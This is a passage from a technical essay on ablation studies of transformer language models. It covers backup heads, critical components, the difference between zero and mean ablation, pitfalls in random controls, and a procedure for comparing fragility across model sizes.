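Neither study shows that self-repair grows with size. Rushing and Nanda found it in models from GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M up to Llama-7B. But it varied so much between heads, and even between tokens for the same head, that they distrust any summary figure. Some removals improved the prediction. Gong and colleagues found that their method for locating backups beat a random choice of heads in eight further models from six families. This suggests that backups are common but doesn't measure how many each model has.

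### Induction heads in GPT-2 and Pythia

The best figures broken down by model size are for induction, the copying of earlier text. An early head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A later induction head then attends to a token whose mark matches the current token, and copies the marked token.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* tests this with 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The gain from copying is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. For each model, the study removes the five heads with the clearest induction pattern. It also removes a larger group of heads whose weights suggest that they exchange information. All removals use mean ablation. The table shows the share of the gain that each removal destroys.

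| Model | Heads in total | Five induction heads | Heads in the group | Whole group | As many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| Pythia-160m | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 97.1% | 2.9% |

The table leaves out GPT-Neo-125M, where the five heads destroyed 63.7%, because removing random heads also did severe damage there.

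Removing five heads causes a much smaller loss in the larger GPT-2 models than dilution alone would predict, and a much larger one in Pythia 2.8B. If the loss fell in proportion to the five heads' share of all heads, the 60.8% loss in GPT-2 small would become about 23% in the medium model and 12% in the large one. For Pythia 2.8B, the same calculation predicts a loss of about 8%, but the actual loss is 41.3%.

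The Pythia comparison is weaker, though, because the smaller model copies badly even when intact. Its loss on the repeated block is 7.33 nats, compared with 0.41 in the 2.8B model.

GPT-2 also shows a noticeable effect, despite the small percentages. In the medium model, removing the five heads raises the loss on the repeated block from 0.20 to 0.62 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token falls from 82% to 54%. In the small model, that probability falls much further, from 81% to about 0.05%.

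GPT-2 medium provides the clearest evidence of backups. Removing the five heads destroys 4.7% of the gain, removing the rest of the group destroys 75.4%, and removing both destroys 93.4%, about 13 points more than the sum. However, the other heads may do most of the copying even when the five are intact, because the study chose the five by where they attend, not by how much they contribute. Removing the five while holding the rest of the group at its original outputs would show whether the rest compensates.

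In GPT-2 large, the group contains a quarter of all heads, and removing it adds 4.8 nats to the loss on ordinary text, well past the tenfold threshold. This destroys copying but also badly damages general prediction, so the result is weak evidence about where the backups for copying are.

GPT-2 small also has backups, mainly for the first step. Removing the main head that marks the previous token destroys 1.9% of the gain, and removing the 24 other members of the group that are not induction heads destroys 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroys 72.9%, nearly five times the sum. Rushing and Nanda had the impression that models don't repair the loss of previous-token and induction heads. But they measured direct contributions to the output, and a head that marks tokens for later heads can be replaceable even if it contributes nothing directly.

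### One head in 24 and one in 384

The Pythia models share their training data, so they allow a cleaner comparison across sizes. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, compared the 14M and 410M models on ambiguous words, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's vectors for the two uses predicted people's judgments of how related the meanings are. In the intact models, this distance explained 15% of the variation in those judgments at 14M and 52% at 410M.

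They then zeroed the query and key matrices of heads that attend to the disambiguating word, so that these heads could no longer attend selectively. Compared with disabling control heads, this removed a further 21% of the 14M model's performance but only 0.7% of the 410M model's.

Much of this could be dilution. The 410M model has 384 heads and the 14M model has 24, so each head in the larger model is a sixteenth as large a share of the total. The remaining factor of about two might come from differences in measurement, because the small model's figure seems to come from the layer with the disabled heads, while the larger model's is an average over all layers.

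The layer-by-layer results for the 410M model suggest a backup. Disabling the heads caused visible damage in the first twelve layers, but by the final layers it had no more effect than disabling control heads. Later layers evidently had another way to get the information, although the results don't show whether they changed their behaviour or would have supplied it anyway. The test covers one task and doesn't show how much either model needs these heads for ordinary text.

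### Whole layers and pruned weights

Researchers can often skip, fold or merge a model's layers with little effect on many tasks, a finding that Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, attribute to Gromov and colleagues and to Lad and colleagues. Dilution also plays a part, because one layer is a twelfth of GPT-2 small but less than a hundredth of Llama 3.1 405B.

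How much a layer matters also depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues found that removing middle-layer components that combine information from different sources harms reasoning most. In Gemma 3 12B, removing such heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, while removing heads that mostly pass information along did the least damage. For recall of single facts, however, McGrath and colleagues found the strongest compensation in the middle layers. After a removal, a model may still recover a single fact but fail at a calculation with many steps.

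Removing all first-layer attention nearly broke the model in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, and compensation was weak in the early layers of Chinchilla. A model that can lose many layers may therefore still be unable to lose its first.

Pruning removes far more weights than removing a single component does, but it targets the least important ones. In *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) deleted the smallest 30% of the weights in twelve models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The resulting changes in loss on mathematics, code and question answering differed by two orders of magnitude, and which of the three was harmed most depended on the model series.

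Size has some predictive value within one model family. In Pythia, a formula that used parameter count, training tokens and initial loss had a prediction error of 0.25 nats on mathematics, compared with 0.41 for a formula that ignored them, though it did worse on question answering. When extended to larger Pythia models, with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, it was less accurate than a curve based only on compression strength. When Cheng and colleagues applied coefficients fitted on Pythia to OLMo 2, the predictions were off by 0.4 to 1.9 nats. Any such prediction therefore has to account for the model's family, and there is no general rule that larger models tolerate pruning better.

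Even such a rule would not show whether large models have critical parts, because deleting the smallest weights would almost certainly leave a super weight in place. A model can lose billions of weights this way and still depend on one that remains.

### Where the argument from redundancy fails

Larger models usually have more heads, neurons and layers, which is the basis for the argument that they are more redundant and that no single part is critical. On its own, having more parts implies only that each contributes a smaller share on average, not that others can take over when one is removed.

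The argument also assumes that the extra parts can do the work of the existing ones. Results from GPT-2 medium support this for copying, and results from Pythia-410M support it for word meanings. There is much less evidence for infrastructure. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* has two further results that show this contrast within the same models. For each model, the study picked two directions in the residual stream that many heads use and that carry more information about position than about the token itself. It then removed the stream's component along those directions before every layer and before the output.

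| Model | Copying gain destroyed | Added loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

GPT-2 medium copies almost as well without its five clearest induction heads, but it loses most of its copying when these two directions are deleted. The heads have backups, but the backups communicate through the same directions. Deleting two random directions instead added at most 0.2 nats. The damage on ordinary text does not shrink steadily with size in either family.

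A direction is not a component in the way a head or a neuron is. In Pythia-6.9B, one of the two directions also lies close to the coordinates with the largest activations, so some of the harm may come from losing a constant. Replacing the deleted content with its mean would show how much.

Another assumption is that a backup can take over once the original component is removed. A model computes its layers in order, so a backup that responds to the removal must come after the removed component and before the blocks that use its output. The backup name movers meet this condition, because the names are still in the residual stream and the model uses the answer only at the end. A backup for massive activations would have almost no layers in which to act, because attention in Llama 2 7B relies on them from the next layer onward. Any later block that might replace them also receives an input distorted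 by their absence.

Infrastructure can still have backups that work all the time, not only after a failure. The four critical neurons in Llama 3.2 1B seem to be an example, since any one of them is enough to prevent a collapse. But such a group protects a model only against losing some of its members, not all of them, and it may not be larger in larger models.

Finally, a model with backups for nearly every part could still have some parts without one. An average over all the heads of Llama 3.1 8B would make the model look safe, despite its universal heads.

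Training may explain why backups are less common for infrastructure. McGrath and colleagues were puzzled that models withstand removals they never encounter in use. They conjecture that training occasionally breaks a component, which would favor models that have another route. Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may instead dedicate particular heads to basic jobs that every text requires. If a part supplies the same constant on every input and never fails during training, training does little to encourage a substitute. Results from MacDrop, which randomly disables such weights during fine-tuning, are consistent with this.

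## How these components distort ablation studies

In most ablation studies, researchers conclude that component X performs a task if the task fails without X. This conclusion holds only if the rest of the model still works without X. If the whole model depends on X, removing it makes every task fail, including the one being tested.

A researcher can tell the two cases apart by measuring how much the removal raises the loss on the task and on ordinary text. Removing a component that serves one task raises the loss a lot on that task but only a little on ordinary text. Removing infrastructure raises both losses a lot, whatever the task.

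The 30 heads that *The Communication Map of a Transformer* links to copying in GPT-2 small pass this test. Fixing their outputs at their average values raises the loss on a repeated block of random tokens from 0.21 to 11.76 nats, but raises the loss on ordinary text by only 0.51 nats. Many studies report only the loss or accuracy on the task, and infrastructure can then distort their results in four ways.

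### General collapse mistaken for a task circuit

A search that ranks heads by how much removing them lowers performance on one task will tend to put the heads that most tasks depend on at the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, zeroing the five heads that *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* identifies as mathematical lowers scores by an average of 50 points on two mathematics tests and 1 point on general tests. Head 29 of the second layer is one of the universal heads, and removing it damages most tasks. Because zeroing it lowers scores on the same mathematics tests by 81 points, a ranking based only on those tests would make it the best "mathematics head" in the model.

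The researchers removed the universal heads from their lists of task-specific heads. A study of mathematics alone would have had no reason to do this, and could have mistaken universal heads for ones specific to mathematics. The first-layer heads in Qwen2.5 that look like a bottleneck for facts may also be universal heads.

Reading a model's wrong answers helps distinguish a general breakdown from a more specific failure. Without head 29, Llama 3.1 8B answers programming problems with rows of repeated punctuation, which suggests a general breakdown. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026), a study of how small models take the final answer from a worked solution, reports a more specific failure. Zeroing five heads in Llama 3.2 1B made it answer 21 of 100 problems wrongly, and 14 of those answers were two or three times the correct number. The model was still doing arithmetic on the right quantity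 in those 14 cases, so it had not collapsed.

Ablating heads that serve a question format, like those in the smaller Llama 3.2 models, can mislead in a similar way. Zeroing one such head cuts accuracy to about chance on both MMLU and WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A safety researcher who used only WMDP might conclude that the model had lost dangerous knowledge, when it may only have lost the ability to handle the format.

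### Zero ablation that deletes a constant

Zeroing the massive activations ruins Llama 2, but setting them to their means is harmless. The same can happen with attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, Liu found that zeroing one head lowered accuracy by 19.4 points, while replacing its output with the average lowered it by only 0.5, so nearly all the damage came from removing the constant part of the head's output. Mean ablation of the top 20 heads together still lowered accuracy by 52 points, so there is still evidence that the group matters, but not that the single head does.

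The choice of method can even reverse a conclusion. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) studies heads in GPT-2 small that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word. Balogh compares them to Bloom filters, which are compact data structures for checking whether an item belongs to a set. If these heads exist to detect repetition, removing them should do more harm in sentences that repeat a word than in sentences that don't. The table shows the change in perplexity on 100 sentences of each kind.

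| Heads removed | Method | Sentences with a repeat | Sentences without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four candidate "Bloom filter" heads | Zero | +14.3% | −0.3% | +14.6% |
| Four candidate "Bloom filter" heads | Mean | +9.3% | +13.0% | −3.7% |
| Four induction heads | Zero | +151.5% | +212.2% | −60.8% |
| Four induction heads | Mean | +1.5% | −0.1% | +1.7% |

Under zero ablation, the candidate heads appear to serve only repetition. Under mean ablation, they matter for sentences with and without a repeat, and slightly more for those without. Balogh relies on the mean-ablation results and concludes that the heads also have other functions.

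Zeroing the induction heads triples perplexity even in a sentence that repeats nothing, where they should matter little because they copy from earlier text. Replacing their outputs with their averages has almost no effect there. The model apparently depends on the heads' average output, which has nothing to do with copying.

The same problem can inflate a circuit, the set of components a researcher keeps because they seem sufficient for a task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that the circuit must include more components when everything outside it is zeroed than when everything outside it is mean-ablated. Its explanation is that zeroing a component irrelevant to the task can still give later, relevant components inputs unlike any in training. Some of the extra components may therefore be in the circuit only because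 they supply constants.

### Random controls that break the model

Researchers usually show that an ablation's effect is specific by comparing it with the effect of removing random components. This comparison works only if the random sets exclude both the components under test and any component whose removal alone breaks the model.

Balogh drew ten control sets, replacing each candidate head with a random head from the same layer. Under zero ablation, the standard deviation across the ten sets was 2,199%, too large to judge an effect of 14.6%. One set with an effect of about 7,000% and nine with no effect would produce that spread. Under mean ablation, the controls averaged −0.5% with a standard deviation of 1.7%.

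Drawing control heads from the same layer as the candidates makes such an accident likely. Two of the four candidates are in the first layer, which has ten other heads. If one of those heads is critical, each control set has a 20% chance of including it, and there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten sets does.

Mean ablation does not always solve the problem. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* used it on GPT-Neo-125M, an EleutherAI model with the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small. Removing the 32 heads linked to copying destroyed 101.3% of the gain from copying, so the model did slightly worse on the repeated block than on the first. But removing random sets matched by layer destroyed a median of 97.1%, and removing random sets drawn only from the other 112 heads destroyed 63.5%. The result therefore provides almost no evidence about the 32 heads, and the paper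 reports it as a caveat.

GPT-Neo's 63.5% is more likely because the model has several critical heads, or is badly damaged by losing any 32 heads, than because it has only one critical head. The figure is the median of five sets, so at least three of them must have done severe damage. A set of 32 heads drawn from 112 has a 29% chance of including any given head. If only one head were critical, the chance that at least three of the five sets included it would be about 14%.

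The paper links the fragility to the residual stream, in which one dimension holds 43% of the variance. Even deleting two random directions from GPT-Neo's stream destroyed 60% to 98% of the copying gain. The concentration of variance may be part of the cause, but it can't fully explain the fragility, because two random directions in a stream of 768 numbers contain on average only 0.26% of a vector's squared length.

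Controls can also overlap with the heads being tested, which can make a specific effect look generic. In Pythia-2.8B, the 443 heads linked to copying make up more than half of many layers, so controls matched by layer had to include 222 of them. Ablating those controls removed 90.5% of the gain, while ablating controls drawn only from the remaining heads removed 2.9%.

The median result across random control sets can hide a contaminated set. Removing the random sets matched to the 24 lesser members of GPT-2 small's copying group destroyed a median of 5.6% of the gain, but one of the five sets destroyed 36.1%. The 24 heads themselves account for 13.5%, which on its own is therefore weak evidence that they help with copying. Removing them together with the previous-token head gives much stronger evidence, because none of the control sets for that joint removal destroyed more than 3.5% of the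 gain.

Matching control heads by layer is still useful because some layers are more fragile than others. Liu found heads in Qwen2.5 1.5B that seemed especially important when the steps of a solution were in order (p < 0.001), but a comparison with random heads from the same layers gave p = 0.38. The model was fragile to almost any removal when the steps were shuffled. Matching by layer removed a false finding in this case, although it also makes a control more likely to contain a critical head.

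### Averages that one component controls

Suppose a researcher removes 1,000 components one at a time. Removing any one of 999 of them raises the loss by 0.002 nats, while removing the remaining one raises it by 5 nats. The increases total 6.998 nats, so that one component accounts for 71% of the mean increase.

Perplexity makes this distortion much worse because it is exponential in the loss. If the intact model has a perplexity of 10, removing an ordinary component raises it by 0.02 and removing the critical one raises it by 1,474.

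| Measure | Median | Mean | Share of the mean due to one component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added loss (nats) | 0.002 | 0.007 | 71% |
| Rise in perplexity | 0.02 | 1.49 | 99% |

Suppose a model has 1,000 components. Removing any one of 999 of them raises perplexity by 0.2%, but removing the critical one adds 5 nats to the loss. A study that averaged over all the components would report a mean rise in perplexity of about 15%. If a second model were identical except that removing its critical component added 6 nats, its mean rise would be 2.7 times as large. The difference between the two means would come entirely from that one component.

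Correlations have the same weakness. Bali and colleagues used the Pearson correlation to relate each head's stability to the raw change in perplexity after its removal. If one of n heads has an enormous effect and the others have almost none, the correlation is approximately

r ≈ z / √(n − 1)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which that head's stability differs from the layer's average. In a layer of 12 heads, a critical head two standard deviations less stable than average would give a correlation of about −0.6, however the other eleven behave. Bali and colleagues report no such head, but a rank correlation would have limited the influence of any single head at almost no cost.

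### How sampling alone makes small models look fragile

A fixed number of randomly chosen heads is more likely to include a given head in a small model than in a large one. Five heads drawn at random from the 144 in GPT-2 small have a 3.5% chance (5/144) of including a particular critical head. If all five are drawn from that head's layer, which has 12 heads, the chance is 42%.

The table compares two invented models. In each, removing the one critical head adds 5 nats to the loss, and removing any other head adds 0.002. Removing several heads adds the sum of their individual effects.

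| | 12 layers of 12 heads | 32 layers of 32 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Five random heads include the critical one | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Five heads from its own layer include it | 42% | 16% |
| At least one of five whole-model draws includes it | 16% | 2.4% |
| Expected added loss from five random heads (nats) | 0.18 | 0.03 |

On average, the small model seems more than five times as fragile as the large one, but both break equally badly when they lose one critical head. A typical study with five draws would probably miss the critical head in the large model and report that the model is robust.

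Drawing the same percentage of heads from each model fixes this bias, but it removes many more heads from the large model, which may do harm for other reasons. Taking the median of many five-head draws also makes the models look alike, at 0.01 nats each. However, the median ignores the critical head, so anyone interested in fragility needs the extremes as well.

### Remedies and their costs

#### Choosing the replacement value

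Mean ablation takes little compute and avoids most of the damage from deleting a constant, but the average depends on the reference text. Resample ablation uses outputs that the component produces on other inputs, but these can pass incorrect information to later layers, and the result is noisy unless you average over many samples.

Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm:

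a* = the value of a that minimises E[ loss( M(X, a), M(X) ) ]

Here M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, and M(X, a) is its prediction with the component fixed at the value a. The loss therefore measures how far the ablated model's prediction is from the intact model's, whether or not the intact model was right.

No input-independent replacement does less damage than the best constant. Let g(a) be the expected loss when the component's output is replaced with the constant a. Zero and mean ablation each use a single value of a, so their expected loss is a value of g. Resample ablation draws a at random, independently of the input, so its expected loss is an average of values of g. Neither can be below the minimum of g. Any damage beyond that minimum comes from a misleading replacement, not from the missing information.

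Li and Janson measured the excess for GPT-2 small's heads and feed-forward blocks on the task of naming the recipient in sentences about Mary and John. They also ranked the components by counterfactual ablation, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage under optimal ablation as a share of damage under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
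|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation overstates the damage ninefold and mean ablation threefold. Zero ablation also has a lower rank correlation, which means it changes which components look important. Counterfactual ablation is a useful reference, but it requires designing sentence pairs for each task, and the replacement output still contains some information about the original sentence.

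Optimal ablation takes more computation because it trains each constant by gradient descent. The best constants also change with the set of components removed, so one can't compute them once and reuse them for every combination. The result holds only for the inputs used in training, so a constant that works well for sentences about Mary and John may work badly on other text.

#### The first token

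Mean ablation should preserve constant activations, but averaging over all positions can erase a constant that occurs at only one. In Llama 2 7B, one coordinate is about 2,600 at the first token and usually close to zero elsewhere, so its mean over a 128-token text is about 20. Setting the coordinate to 20 everywhere removes more than 99% of the first token's value, almost as much as zero ablation would, and gives the other tokens a value about 100 times the median magnitude.

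Using a separate mean for the first token, or leaving that token alone, avoids this problem, but the replacement then keeps some information about position. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* deliberately averages over positions because copying depends on position, and its ablations are meant to remove that information too. Averaging this way might also explain some of the damage from its GPT-Neo controls. Repeating them with a separate first-token mean would be a simple check.

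#### More controls and joint removals

Measuring loss on ordinary text is the safeguard that needs the least computation, adding one evaluation per ablation. Good controls that remove random sets of heads need more. For a 95% chance of including a given critical head at least once, a study needs about 85 random sets of five heads in GPT-2 small and about 610 in a model with 1,024 heads. Liu drew 1,000 sets for Llama 3.2 1B. If the aim is to find critical heads, removing every head once is a better use of computing time, since it takes 144 runs in GPT-2 small and 1,024 in the larger model and misses no single critical head.

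Removing several components together can reveal backups that removing one at a time does not. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Liu zeroed heads in order of how strongly they attend to the answer. Removing five had almost no effect. Accuracy was still 86% after 14, fell to 68% after 15 and reached 22% after 20. A researcher who stopped at five would have concluded that these heads don't matter.

But a larger group is also more likely to include infrastructure. Liu's mean ablation of the same 20 heads caused a 33.5-point drop, only 43% of the drop from zeroing them, so more than half of the drop from zeroing may come from removing the heads' constant average output.

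### When zero ablation is the right test

Zero ablation is appropriate for testing whether a model survives the loss of a part. Pruning a weight sets it to zero, and a hardware fault won't replace a head's output with its average. Zeroing Llama 2's massive activations therefore tests whether one failure can disable the model. Replacing them with their mean does no harm, so relying on that result would give false reassurance.

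I find this defence convincing for claims about robustness, but it does not rescue claims about function.

If removing a head breaks the model because a constant it supplied is now missing, the head is critical but may have nothing to do with the task under study.

Running both mean and zero ablation is more informative than running only one. The damage under mean ablation shows roughly how much the model depends on the component's information about the input, and the additional damage under zero ablation shows how much it depends on the component's constant output. For Liu's single head in Gemma 2 2B, mean ablation does 0.5 points of damage and zero ablation does an additional 18.9.

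The distinction also matters to engineers who prune heads. A head's average output is a fixed vector, so they can add it back as a bias with almost no overhead. If they do, mean ablation is the realistic test of what pruning would do.

### A procedure for comparing model sizes

1. Choose models from one family, and decide whether the question concerns robustness or function. Use zero ablation for robustness and mean or optimal ablation for function. If the budget allows, run zero and mean ablation in every model.
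2. Before testing any task, remove every head once and measure the added loss on ordinary text, in nats per token. Test candidate super weights and the top neurons of the layer where massive activations arise in the same way.
3. List every component that adds a large loss, using the same threshold for all the models. Report how many each model has and how much damage each one does. These figures answer the question about fragility directly.
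4. For claims about a task, keep the listed components intact in both the test sets and the controls. Excluding them only from the controls would make the test sets look special.
5. Give the first token its own mean, or leave it unchanged, and do the same in every model.
6. Draw at least 100 control sets per model, matched by layer and with no members of the test set. Where a layer has too few other heads, match by size alone and say so. Report the median, the maximum and the full distribution of added loss.
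7. Repeat the comparison with equal numbers of components and with equal percentages. A trend that appears under only one of the two may come from sampling.
8. Remove the highest-ranked components in growing groups, and compare each group's damage with the sum of its members' separate effects. Measure the loss on ordinary text at every step, so that a general collapse does not pass for the loss of a backup.
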